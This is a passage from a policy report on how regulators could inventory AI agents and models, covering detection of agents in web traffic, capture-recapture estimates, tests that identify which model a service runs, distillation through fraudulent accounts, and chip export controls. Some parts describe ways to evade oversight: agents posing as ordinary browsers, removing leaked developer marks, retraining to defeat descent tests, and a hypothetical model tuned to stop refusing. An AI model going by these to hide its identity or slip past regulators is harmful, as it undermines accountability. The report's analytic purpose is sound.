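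Even a complete index of products would not show how many agents exist. Thirteen of the 30 products are platforms, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio, where businesses build their own agents. Each platform could host thousands of agents known only to its operator and customers. Nine products also let customers choose between models from different companies, so the underlying model listed in a register would vary by customer.

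Regulators could also look for agents through the tools they connect to. Twenty of the 30 products support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting a model to outside software such as a calendar or a database. Whoever runs that software can see the requests arriving. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, reports that 70% of the commands that request data from the payments company Stripe come from agents. At Alpaca, which lets software trade shares, agents went from making under 10% of monthly requests to 30% in one quarter. These companies know who holds the accounts, so their records are much more useful to a regulator than an anonymous scan. But many business agents work only inside a firm's own customer database and never contact an outside tool. A count of tools also doesn't give the number of agents, since one agent can use twenty tools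 and one tool can serve thousands of agents.

### How an agent looks to a website

Each request to a website comes from an internet address and carries a line of text, the user-agent string, that names the program sending it. The sender can put anything in that line, so an agent can be labeled as Chrome. If the developer publishes the string and the addresses its agents use, the website can check that a request with that string comes from one of those addresses. The developers of seven products in the index published both. Six other products used strings like Chrome's and connected from home internet addresses or users' own computers, which makes them look like ordinary visitors.

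A signed request is stronger evidence because the website can check the agent's digital signature against a public key that the developer has published. In the index, only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects traffic for a large share of websites, has since created a "signed agents" category for such software (*The age of agents*). ChatGPT Agent's signature shows that a request came from that product but not which customer sent it, so an investigator would still have to ask OpenAI who the customer was.

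The agents Loosemore describes work inside the customer's own browser session, so the site records their visits as human even if the agents do nothing to disguise themselves.

Software that tries to recognise agents by their behaviour also mistakes people for agents. Osmonbekov cites a University of Bamberg study in which detection systems wrongly obstructed 7% to 15% of real traffic. Suppose 2% of visits to a site come from undeclared agents, and a detector catches 80% of those but also flags 7% of human visits. It would flag about 8.5% of all visits, more than four times the true share of agents, and about four out of five flagged visits would be by people.

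Declaring an agent can also put it at a disadvantage. In July Cloudflare began to let site owners set separate rules for "Agent" traffic, which it defines as automated activity acting in real time on a person's behalf. Since 15 September it has blocked this traffic by default on pages with advertisements at newly added sites, reasoning that the owner meant a person to see them (Cloudflare, *Your site, your rules*, 2026). A declared agent is therefore blocked from these pages by default, while one that looks like a person gets in. Some developers also dispute that their agents should have to identify themselves. According to Staufer and colleagues, Amazon threatened legal action over Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, because it did not identify itself, while Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for its user is just like a human assistant. If more sites block declared agents,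 the share of agents that declare themselves will probably fall, and counts based on declarations will miss more agents.

### What traffic figures measure

Cloudflare's figures for 2026 are now often used to describe the spread of agents. In July, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear announced in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that "agent traffic" had passed a historic threshold, with more than half of internet traffic now non-human. Osmonbekov puts the figure at 57.5% of requests for web pages in June.

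Most of that traffic comes from automated programs other than agents, such as those that index pages for search engines. Cloudflare's data for 2025 allow a rough breakdown. PPC Land reports that humans made 43.5% of page requests, automated systems unrelated to AI 47.9%, and Google's main crawler, which serves both its search engine and its AI, 4.5%. All other AI bots, including programs that collect training data, made 4.2%, according to Cloudflare's own review of the year. On these numbers humans were already in the minority in 2025, so the announcement that bots had overtaken them in 2026 must rest on a different measure. Thales, a French technology group, dates the crossover to 2023.

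The reported growth rates are large but hard to reconcile. Osmonbekov cites the security company HUMAN, which found that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew 7,851% in a year, or about 80-fold. Hadfield and colleagues credit Cloudflare with a figure of more than 1,700%, or about 18-fold. Both figures may be accurate for each company's own customers. Neither measures the number of agents, because one agent might request a single page and another 300 to compare prices.

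Cloudflare handles more than 20% of the web, which gives it one of the widest views of any company. It can't see requests to the rest of the web, or agents that work entirely inside a company's systems. It may also count an agent in someone's ordinary browser as a person, and so overstate the human share of its traffic. Its figures would help a regulator judge whether agent use is growing and which declared agents are busiest, but would be of little use in deciding whether a register is complete.

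### Estimating a total from two incomplete lists

Two partial lists can reveal more than either one alone. Suppose a register has 600 operators, a scan finds 500, and 300 are on both. The register therefore contains 300 of the scan's 500, or 60%. If the scan found a fair sample of all operators, the register should contain about 60% of the rest as well, so the total is 600 ÷ 0.6 = 1,000. In general, the estimate is

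total = (number on first list × number on second list) ÷ number on both.

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way. They mark and release one catch, then check how many fish in the next catch have marks. In the example, the two lists together contain 800 different operators, and the estimate implies that another 200 are on neither. Chance alone would usually move the estimated total of 1,000 by no more than about 50 either way.

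The method assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that the scan is equally likely to find a registered operator and an unregistered one. It found 300 of the 600 registered operators, so it found one for each one it missed. It also found 200 unregistered operators. If they are just as easy to find, it missed another 200. But an operator that avoids the register may also close its ports, use an ordinary browser and buy through a foreign reseller. The scan would then miss more unregistered operators for each one it found:

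| Unregistered operators the scan finds for each one it misses | Operators on neither list | True total | Share on the register |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 900 | 67% |
| 1 (independent) | 200 | 1,000 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 400 | 1,200 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 800 | 1,600 | 38% |
| 0.1 | 2,000 | 2,800 | 21% |

The regulator would have the same 600, 500 and 300 in every row, so it could not tell from the lists which row was true. If it assumed independence when the last row was correct, it would report 60% coverage when the real figure was 21%. Operators that no scan could find would raise the total further without changing either list.

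The case in the first row is also possible. A scan for open Ollama servers finds operators who left a server unprotected, and they may be less likely than careful firms to have registered. The scan would then find unregistered operators more easily than registered ones, and the register would be more complete than the estimate suggested.

Poor matching also makes a register look less complete than it is, as Advani and colleagues found when they compared names on Britain's lists of foreign landowners. If officials in the example failed to match 60 of the 300 operators on both lists, they would estimate a total of 1,250 and coverage of 48%. The two lists must also cover the same kind of thing over the same period. A scan that counts all the servers seen over ten months, many of them online for a day, can't be compared with a register of firms on 1 January.

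Once the European Commission publishes its list of systemic-risk models, anyone could try the method first on models by comparing that list with Epoch AI's. Famous models would be on both lists and unreleased ones would probably be on neither, so the lists would be far from independent and the estimate would make the Commission's list look more complete than it is.

A regulator could avoid the problem when counting operators by inspecting firms chosen at random from the company register, much as tax authorities choose returns for random audits. This would be expensive because most of the firms inspected would not be operators. If one firm in 100 ran agents for others, inspecting 2,000 firms would turn up about 20 operators. That is enough to tell 60% coverage from 20%, but not from 45%. The sample would also leave out anyone who runs agents without a company.

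## Technical tests of which model lies behind a service

A firm could lie in an inventory entry about which model its service runs, or its supplier could have misled it. Researchers have developed four kinds of test that could check such an entry.

| Test | Question | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers | Does this service behave like model X? | To send prompts and read the replies, and a trusted copy of X |
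| Fingerprint | Which known model does this service most resemble? | To send prompts and read the replies, and stored answers from many known models |
| Descent test | Did someone make this model from X? | Access to X, and either the suspect's replies or its parameters |
| Developer's mark | Does this model carry the mark that X's developer put in it? | Usually just the suspect's replies, and the developer's secret |

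If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, as Alder does in the running example, its official service can stand in for the trusted copy.

### Comparing answers with a known copy

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same prompt differently each time. A tester therefore has to compare many answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, took 25 short passages from Wikipedia, asked for about ten continuations of each, and did the same with a reference copy of the model. They scored the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both had the same word or piece of a word. The distance between the service and the copy is then

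distance = (average similarity within the copy's answers) + (average similarity within the service's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets).

Suppose two answers from the copy match at 12 positions on average, as do two answers from the service. If an answer from the copy and one from the service also match at 12, the distance is zero, as it should be for the same model. If they match at only 7, the distance is 10. Two sets of answers from the same model can differ by chance, so Gao and colleagues worked out how large the distance gets in that case and set the alarm at a level it exceeds only 5% of the time.

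In trials where researchers compressed a model to make it cheaper to run or altered it to leave a hidden pattern in its text, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%. It detected every swap between unrelated models, but only about three-quarters of swaps between closely related ones, such as the small and large versions of Llama 3.1. It detected light fine-tuning more than half the time.

The researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints in the summer of 2024, counting each model sold by each company as one endpoint. Nine companies were selling four of Meta's open-weight Llama models, and 11 of the endpoints gave answers that differed from those of the models Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1, so a regulator could test 10,000 services for under $10,000.

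A difference doesn't prove that a seller substituted another model, since the seller may have compressed the right one or set it up badly. The size of the difference doesn't prove it either, since one company's version of a small Llama model differed from Meta's original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

Several later studies try to distinguish honest variation from model substitution. *CertClaim* (2026) points out that earlier tests compare a service with the claimed model under a single set of settings, so an honest provider that changes its settings appears to have substituted another model. Reported false-alarm rates can hide this problem. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), which covers 16 models from ten families, defines a false alarm as rejecting an honest service that uses the reference settings, so the rate could be higher for honest services that use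 other settings.

*API-TAIL* (2026) uses a measure of how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. Changing the settings shifts this measure for all the answers together, whereas a substitute model writes individual answers that stay surprising under any settings. This difference helps detect a seller who sends only some requests to a cheaper model. Other tests that had to tolerate the same settings an honest seller might use had no power to detect a 10% substitution from 200 requests.

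According to *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), if a share ε of requests goes to a different model, the number of queries a tester needs to detect the substitution grows roughly with 1/ε in some cases and 1/ε² in others. Detecting a substitution in 10% of requests would therefore take about 10 or 100 times as many queries as detecting a complete one.

### Fingerprints and the audit of resellers

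Comparing a service with one known copy of a model can show that an inventory entry is doubtful, but not which model the service is running. A fingerprint is a set of prompts whose answers differ enough between models to identify them. LLMmap, for example, sends a few specially written prompts and finds the closest match among stored answers from known models. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, to which the model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer. On 16 commercial endpoints, it detected all 155 substitutions from which a seller might profit and wrongly rejected none of 16 honest controls. Sixteen controls is a small sample, though, and a test that wrongly rejected 17% of honest services would still have about a one in twenty chance of passing all of them.

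Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (*Real Money, Fake Models*, 2026) used LLMmap to audit unofficial resellers, which sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without the developers' permission, often in countries the developers don't serve. They found 17 of these resellers in the code behind 187 research papers and tested three popular ones in late 2025. Each sold the same eight models, for a total of 24 endpoints.

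At 11 of the 24 endpoints (46%), the fingerprint matched a different model from the one advertised. At three others, it matched the advertised model, but the answers differed more than usual from the official service's. The "GPT-5" sold by two resellers most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, and one reseller charged the official GPT-5 price.

The 46% figure probably overstates the amount of fraud. The closest match came from another developer in only four of the 11 mismatches. In the other seven, it was another model or version from the same developer. Two of those seven matched a larger model from the same family as the one on sale, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini. A reseller would lose money by making that swap, so these two may be fingerprinting errors.

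The researchers measured such errors on three honest endpoints and three with known substitutions. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions, while Gao and colleagues' test wrongly flagged 4.7% and missed 18.7%. At a 3% false-alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one mismatch on average, so chance can't explain the 11 mismatches. But none of the three known substitutions was between a model and its "mini" version, so the 3% rate may not apply to such pairs.

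A matching fingerprint didn't guarantee the same behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the right fingerprint at all three resellers, but it answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% through Google's own service. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had reduced how much the model reasons before answering, which saves money. An inventory entry naming Gemini 2.5 Flash would be correct for all three, but an official who relied on Google's test results would misjudge what customers were getting.

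The audit is also only a snapshot of three resellers, which could change suppliers at any time. Four of the 17 had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

*CertClaim* mentions a fingerprint based on which of several equivalent tools an agent chooses, which might help with agents whose text outsiders rarely see. It also reports that, with fingerprints in general, a version authorised by the developer can look closer to another model, while a copy fine-tuned by someone else still looks closest to the original. If Elm, the firm with machines in its basement, trained an open-weight model to stop refusing dangerous requests, a fingerprint would probably identify the result as the ordinary model.

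### Tracing a copy to its parent

If someone found a dangerous flaw in an open-weight model, a regulator would want to find the models that others had made from it. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for this that needs only the suspect model's replies. The tester sends up to 3,000 random prompts to the suspect and the possible parent, and counts how often both continue with the same word. The tester then compares the suspect with control models, which do similar work but have no connection with it. For example, 60% agreement with the parent means little on its own, but it is evidence that the suspect was made from the parent if the suspect agrees with every control no more than 45% of the time and the gap is too large to be chance.

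The trial covered more than 600 fairly small models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts, the test found 80% to 90% of the derived models, and 90% to 95% of the parents it named were correct. When the tester already suspected a particular parent, nearly all the positive results were correct.

With more prompts, the test found more derived models but also made more mistakes, because it began to pick up faint resemblances between models with no common ancestor. The choice of controls mattered even more. On the more varied of two collections, the test was right less than 10% of the time when it used only four randomly chosen controls. Coding models resemble each other, so an auditor who used only general chatbots as controls could easily mistake that resemblance for descent.

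*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests whether a suspect model is derived from a particular parent model by looking for inherited mistakes. The test uses 40 multiple-choice questions that the parent consistently gets wrong in a way that an unrelated model seldom does. It asks the suspect each question with the options in four different orders and counts how often the suspect makes the same mistake. Across 770 pairs of models, 98 of them related, it recognised 87.8% of the related pairs and wrongly flagged 1% of the others.

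At the same false-alarm rate, four older methods recognised 7% to 19% of the related pairs, with Nikolić and colleagues' test at 19%. Much of the gap arose because the researchers sent some models plain text and others a chat format. When all the models received plain text, the best older method recognised 82% and Stemma 90%. Stemma also recognised 93.5% of related pairs when the changes involved no further training, such as new background instructions or access to a document search.

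Both studies assume that the provider isn't trying to defeat the test. Their models were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters, so the error rates may differ for frontier models.

Heavy retraining makes descent harder to detect. Nikolić and colleagues warn that enough of it can remove the similarity their test relies on. An experiment in *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) gives an idea of how this happens by fine-tuning image generators and repeatedly measuring how far each one had moved from its base. One version of Stable Diffusion, trained on anime pictures, was at a distance of 0.70 after 250 training steps and 1.45 after 4,000. The distance grew in all four training runs, but the true base was still the nearest known model in 10 of the 12 checks.

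A tester who has the suspect model's parameters can compare models more directly. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) distinguishes tests that analyse only the parameters from tests that also run the model. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) used a measure calculated from the parameters and found that fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 were very close to the original, while unrelated models were far from it. Extensive fine-tuning can still make some of these measures less reliable. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that two of them gave clearly lower similarity scores for some fine-tuned models, while the paper's own method showed a near-perfect match for all of them.

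Parameter tests would suit an inspection of Elm, because an inspector could copy the model from its machines. For Alder or a large reseller, the regulator would have to either order the firm to hand over the model, its most valuable asset, or run the test on the firm's premises.

Two disputes involving evidence from model parameters arose in January 2026 from a South Korean government programme for Korean models built from scratch. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that the head of a rival start-up accused Upstage, one of the competitors, of deriving its model from one by the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. He cited a 96.8% similarity between one small group of parameters in the two models. Upstage held a public session the next day and disclosed its full training record. The dispute ended within days, after technical verification and a public apology,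 according to Yoo (2026), in *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions*, and Upstage went on to the next phase of the programme. A 96.8% similarity means little unless one knows how similar unrelated models are on the same measure.

Another comparison suggested that Naver Cloud's model contained an image-processing component from Alibaba's Qwen. Asia Business Daily reports that Naver acknowledged this and called it a deliberate engineering decision. The government ruled that Naver had failed the independence requirement by using the component's parameters without modification, and Naver was eliminated from the competition. In both cases the comparison raised suspicion, but the developer's records or admission settled the question. Regulators could make such questions easier to settle by requiring developers to keep training records.

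### Marks placed by the developer

A developer can also put a mark in a model before releasing it, usually by training it to give a particular reply to a secret prompt. Anyone who knows the prompt can later send it to a suspect service and check for the reply. An unrelated model is very unlikely to produce it.

Several marks survive ordinary fine-tuning. In *FPEdit* (2025), an average of 98.25% of the marked replies still worked after the researchers retrained all of a model's parameters on new tasks. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that marks survived almost completely in models with three to seven billion parameters and slightly less well in smaller ones, though the test covered only ten marked versions of each model.

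Marks work less well when someone changes a model in other ways. One of the marks that *CTCC* (2025) compares stopped working even though the marked model still made up 80% of the altered one. *EverTracer* (2025) reports that some alterations cut its own mark's success rate to below 30%. A statistical score based on the same mark still separated marked from unmarked models, at 0.74 or higher on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

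The larger limitation is that developers must add a mark before release, so marks can't help identify open-weight models that people have already downloaded without one. An inventory could include marks if developers gave the regulator their secrets in confidence, but if the secrets leaked, people would know which replies to remove. Developers could instead keep the secrets and run the checks themselves when the regulator asked, but the regulator would then depend on their honesty.

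### A base model missing from the announcement

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers, launched a coding model called Composer 2. The announcement didn't mention that Cursor had built it from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. VentureBeat reports that a developer found this out within hours by inspecting the traffic from his own copy of Cursor, which contained the name of the model. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits the discovery to Moonshot employees who examined the model.

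Cursor then confirmed the connection. Moonshot said in a public statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces, that Cursor had access to Kimi through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, a hosting company. So there is no sign that Cursor copied the model without permission, but its customers hadn't known where the model came from. Cursor later published a paper on how it trained Composer 2, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor used the same recipe for Composer 2.5.

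According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the finished model went into the base. Cursor's own training would then have used about three times as much computing power as the base model's, far above the one-third at which the EU treats a modifier as the provider of a new model. This is much heavier retraining than ordinary fine-tuning, so it is uncertain whether a descent test would have detected Kimi. A stray label revealed the connection without any statistics. A rule requiring developers to name the base model in their filings would have been simpler still, and regulators could then have used descent tests to check the answer.

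### One hundred copies among 10,000 services

Suppose a regulator tests 10,000 services for undeclared copies of one model, and 100 of them are copies. If the test detects 90% of the copies but also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,900 services, it would flag 90 services correctly and 99 wrongly, so more than half of the 189 flagged services would not be copies.

These rates are realistic. Stemma's 87.8% detection rate and 1% false alarm rate would give 88 true hits and 99 false ones. The rates that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues measured for LLMmap would give 95 true hits and 297 false ones.

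The value of a hit depends mostly on how common copies are among the services tested. With 90% detection and 1% false alarms:

| Services tested | Copies among them | True hits | False alarms | Share of hits that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chosen without suspicion | 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 10,000 chosen without suspicion | 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 100 that someone has reported | 30 | 27 | 1 | 96% |

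The same positive result is therefore strong evidence against a service that a former employee or a rival has already reported, and weak evidence against one that a sweep has flagged. A sweep could still help officials decide whom to question, because writing to 189 firms is much easier than writing to 10,000. But a positive result alone shouldn't lead to a fine or a shutdown. Zhang, Safronov and Martin say that Stemma should not be the only basis for enforcement.

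Searching for copies of several models at once produces more false alarms. If the regulator tested each service separately against 30 possible parent models, with a 1% chance of a false alarm each time, it would flag about 26% of innocent services, or about 2,600 firms. Nikolić and colleagues reduce this problem by first finding the closest candidate and then testing whether it is significantly closer than all the others.

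The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for nine out of ten hits in the original example to be correct. To be confident of a rate that low, researchers would need to test about 3,000 unrelated models without a false alarm. Stemma's benchmark had 672 unrelated pairs, so its 1% false-alarm rate amounts to six or seven pairs.

If a second test's errors were independent of the first's, running it on the 189 flagged services would leave 81 true hits and about one false alarm. But unrelated models that learned from similar text might resemble each other on both tests. If half of the false alarms recurred, about 50 would remain alongside the 81 true hits.

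Checking declared entries in bulk has the same weakness. If 2% of 10,000 declared entries were false, Gao and colleagues' test, with the error rates from the reseller audit, would flag about 163 of the 200 false entries and about 458 honest ones. But a firm with a declared entry has told the regulator which model to test for. The regulator can ask for the firm's settings and repeat the test on the declared model with those settings, which should clear many of the honest firms. These spot checks would also give operators a reason to declare the right model.

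These tests work only if the tester can get answers directly from the model. A shop's customer who receives a payment reminder from one of Dogwood's agents sees one short letter, written to Dogwood's instructions. A regulator would need the power to demand a direct connection for testing, and would have to test again whenever Dogwood changed suppliers. Monthly reports from suppliers such as Birch, the cloud company, would avoid the repeated tests and cover every request instead of a sample.

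Providers could also prove which model they are running. Gao and colleagues discuss mathematical proofs that a particular model produced an answer, but one system from 2022 took 41 minutes to produce such a proof for a single prediction by an image model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) evaluates a hardware alternative, a protected area of a chip that can certify which software it is running. This could suit Birch and other large hosts, whose customers might pay for the assurance. Elm has no customers, so it would have no reason to use such a chip unless the law required one.

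## Cases of use hidden behind subsidiaries, resellers and false accounts

Technical tests can show which model a supplier is running, but suppliers don't always know who their customers are. A documented case proves that somebody got around a supplier's checks. It doesn't show how common this is, because successful concealment is never documented.

### Accounts used by Chinese AI developers

In February 2026 Anthropic, which doesn't sell its Claude models in China, announced that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used them through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to the three companies, including more than 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. The purpose was distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Distillation is common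 and not in itself illegal, but Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing models. OpenAI complained to a congressional committee about DeepSeek in the same month.

The 24,000 accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each. If an exchange cost ten cents, that is less than $70 per account and about $1.6 million in total. Spending per account may have been higher, because Anthropic also reported that one resale network ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time and mixed in requests from other customers. But even at ten times the cost, a rule requiring a register number from every account that spent over $10,000 a month would have missed nearly all of them. Only someone who knew that the accounts were connected would have noticed the total.

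In September the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named. The agencies found that the campaigns had begun by late 2024, so the users were hidden for more than a year before the first of these announcements. According to the agencies, the companies spread their requests over several suppliers so that none would see the whole campaign. Some requests went through ordinary accounts and cloud companies, some through resellers whose systems automatically remove details of the user, and others through "transfer stations", a grey market of intermediaries that resell access in places the American companies don't serve.

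The agencies report that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which came out after Anthropic had publicly accused Moonshot in February. If this is right, neither the accusation nor Anthropic's checks stopped Moonshot, even though Anthropic was already looking for it.

Some of the hidden use was ordinary. MiniMax's programmers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, for their own work. A regulator's list of Anthropic's business customers would not have included them.

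The agencies published no account records, and much of what they know probably came from the American companies, so the advisory may not be independent confirmation of what Anthropic announced. The advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models or merged two lists.

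DeepSeek had already answered an earlier version of the accusation in its paper on R1, published in *Nature* in September 2025. The company said that the base model's training data came from ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so its model could have learned from them indirectly. In talks with the United States in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). That is a reasonable reply to the complaint about copying, but it doesn't address who held the accounts.

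The agencies recommend that model companies, cloud companies and resellers compare what they see, because each has only part of the traffic. Monthly supplier reports to a regulator would serve the same purpose if they covered small accounts and included data, such as payment details, that could link accounts. Transfer stations would still be a gap, because their owners have strong reasons not to report.

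### Chips that went to someone else

Since 2022, the United States has required a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China. Some buyers have obtained them by having someone else place the order.

In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty to smuggling. Between October 2024 and May 2025 they exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. False paperwork hid the real recipients until federal investigators uncovered the scheme.

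In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York brought a larger case, still unproven, against three people connected with the Californian server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders. According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, and at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. Prosecutors also allege that the group staged what inspectors saw. Super Micro itself was not a defendant. If the charges are true, the company's customer checks failed because some insiders were working against them, and an official who relied on its sales records would also have been deceived.

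Huawei's use of an intermediary is the clearest example of a manufacturer not knowing its customer. American rules had barred the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to study them, found a TSMC chip inside one of Huawei's AI processors. The order had come from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied having any business with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, later estimated that the order came to more than two million chips. TSMC's own checks had missed the link to Huawei despite the size of the order.

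The US government responded in January 2025 by requiring manufacturers to presume that an advanced chip is restricted if its designer is not on an approved or authorised list. A further rule in November 2026 gave manufacturers fewer ways to overcome that presumption, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. The list works as a small register, enforced by refusing service. Legitimate designers have a strong reason to get onto it, and a front company has to persuade an official as well as a salesperson.

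Convictions probably account for a small part of the chips smuggled. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. At $30,000 a chip, Hsu's $160 million would buy about 5,300, or 4% of the middle estimate. The range is too wide to show whether the problem is minor or very large, because the estimate relies on press reports, online sellers and similar traces, but it is one of the few attempts to measure how common any of this concealment is.

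Smuggled chips also weaken one of the better checks on a list of frontier developers. If a run of 10^26 operations occupies 10,000 chips, as calculated earlier, 140,000 smuggled chips would be enough for 14 such runs at once. They are probably scattered among many buyers, but if a developer gathered 10,000 of them in its own building, no cloud company's invoices would reveal it.

### Subsidiaries that are on no list

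The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the department's export controls, keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that exporters can't supply without a licence. Exporters check customers' names against the list. A subsidiary with a different name is a separate legal person, so under this approach it is free to buy unless BIS lists it too.

BIS added Inspur Group, a large Chinese server maker, to its Entity List in March 2023 but didn't add six Inspur subsidiaries until March 2025. Nobody had concealed their relationship to the company, and officials could have found it in public records.

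In September 2025 BIS issued a rule that would have closed this gap by extending the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed organisations, even if they owned it jointly or through other companies. If two listed firms held 30% and 25% of a company, it would be restricted because their combined stake was 55%. If a listed firm owned half of one company, which owned half of another, the second company would also be restricted, although the listed firm's effective share in it was only a quarter.

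The rule applied for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, as part of a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. On 9 November 2026, China's commerce ministry announced that it would keep its own export controls on 16 American organisations suspended for another two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). In early December 2026, therefore, a majority-owned subsidiary of a listed company was again unrestricted unless BIS had named it. The rule will return in January unless the two governments agree on another extension.

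The ownership rule is an attractive model for an AI inventory because it covers new companies automatically, while a list of names is out of date as soon as somebody registers a new company. A regulator could likewise extend a duty on Alder, the frontier developer in the running example, to every company that Alder controls.

Somebody has to know who owns what, and BIS put that work on exporters. An exporter that knew a customer had a listed owner would have had to find out the size of the stake, or apply for a licence if it couldn't. It would often have relied on company registers with the same faults that auditors found in Britain's. A listed firm could also keep its own stake at 49%, or have a friend hold the rest. Rowan, the investor who split a 12% stake among three holding companies, would easily stay under a 50% threshold.

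So the rule would work well for firms like Inspur, whose ownership is publicly known, but poorly for firms that deliberately hide theirs. It would be good enough for listing frontier developers and their subsidiaries, because most of those subsidiaries appear in published accounts.

### Checks on cloud customers

A company that can't buy chips can rent them from a cloud provider. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identities of every foreign customer and its beneficial owners, and to make sure that their foreign resellers ran the same checks. The providers would also have had to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

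This would have filled the largest gap in the chain from Alder to its users. If Birch, the cloud company, were American, it would have had to know who was behind Cedar, its foreign reseller, and Cedar would have had to identify Dogwood, the start-up that runs agents. The experiments on incorporation services suggest that some resellers would have asked for very little information, but Birch would at least have had a duty to look into it.

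The Commerce Department has not finalized the proposal. The reporting of training runs rested on the Biden executive order that President Trump revoked. The identity checks rested on an order Trump signed in January 2021, but the department has not finalized those either.

Renting chips abroad became an accepted way to get around the limits on buying them. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, would use about 2,300 of Nvidia's best chips in a data centre in Jakarta. Nvidia had sold them to Aivres, an American server maker partly owned by Inspur, which sold them to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat. This broke no rules at the time, because the chips were in Indonesia under an Indonesian owner and export controls applied to the hardware, not to people using it remotely.

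A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 changes that. BIS (2026) said it was meant to stop anyone from getting around existing restrictions by renting computing power in a third country. As Morrison Foerster explain, the rule requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. It also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, expects much closer scrutiny of sales to foreign data centres that serve outside customers.

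The new rule is the nearest thing to a replacement for the customer checks, but it does a different job:

| | Proposal of January 2024 | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | American cloud companies and their foreign resellers | Advanced chips in data centres that serve certain foreign customers |
| Customers it concerns | All foreign customers | Those with headquarters or an ultimate parent in an embargoed country or Macau, if they use "significant" computing power |
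| What officials would learn | Which foreign customers were training large models with dangerous cyber abilities | What appears in licence applications, and reports of exempt sales to American-owned buyers in the five added countries |
| Status in December 2026 | Never made final | In force |

The older proposal would have been better for an inventory, because cloud companies would have had to collect names for every foreign account, and a regulator could have asked for them later. Under the new rule, a data centre only has to establish whether a large customer belongs to a company from a restricted country. If it does not, the data centre has no further reason to find out who the customer is.

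The answer also depends on the customer's "ultimate parent", so a customer that hides its parent can pass. The test sets no ownership percentage, so investors have no reason to stop at 49%, but it is harder to decide who the parent is when several investors share control. The rule covers computing power, so it seems unlikely to reach someone who buys answers from a finished model, as the Chinese developers in Anthropic's announcement did.

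### An attack that its own operator didn't recognise

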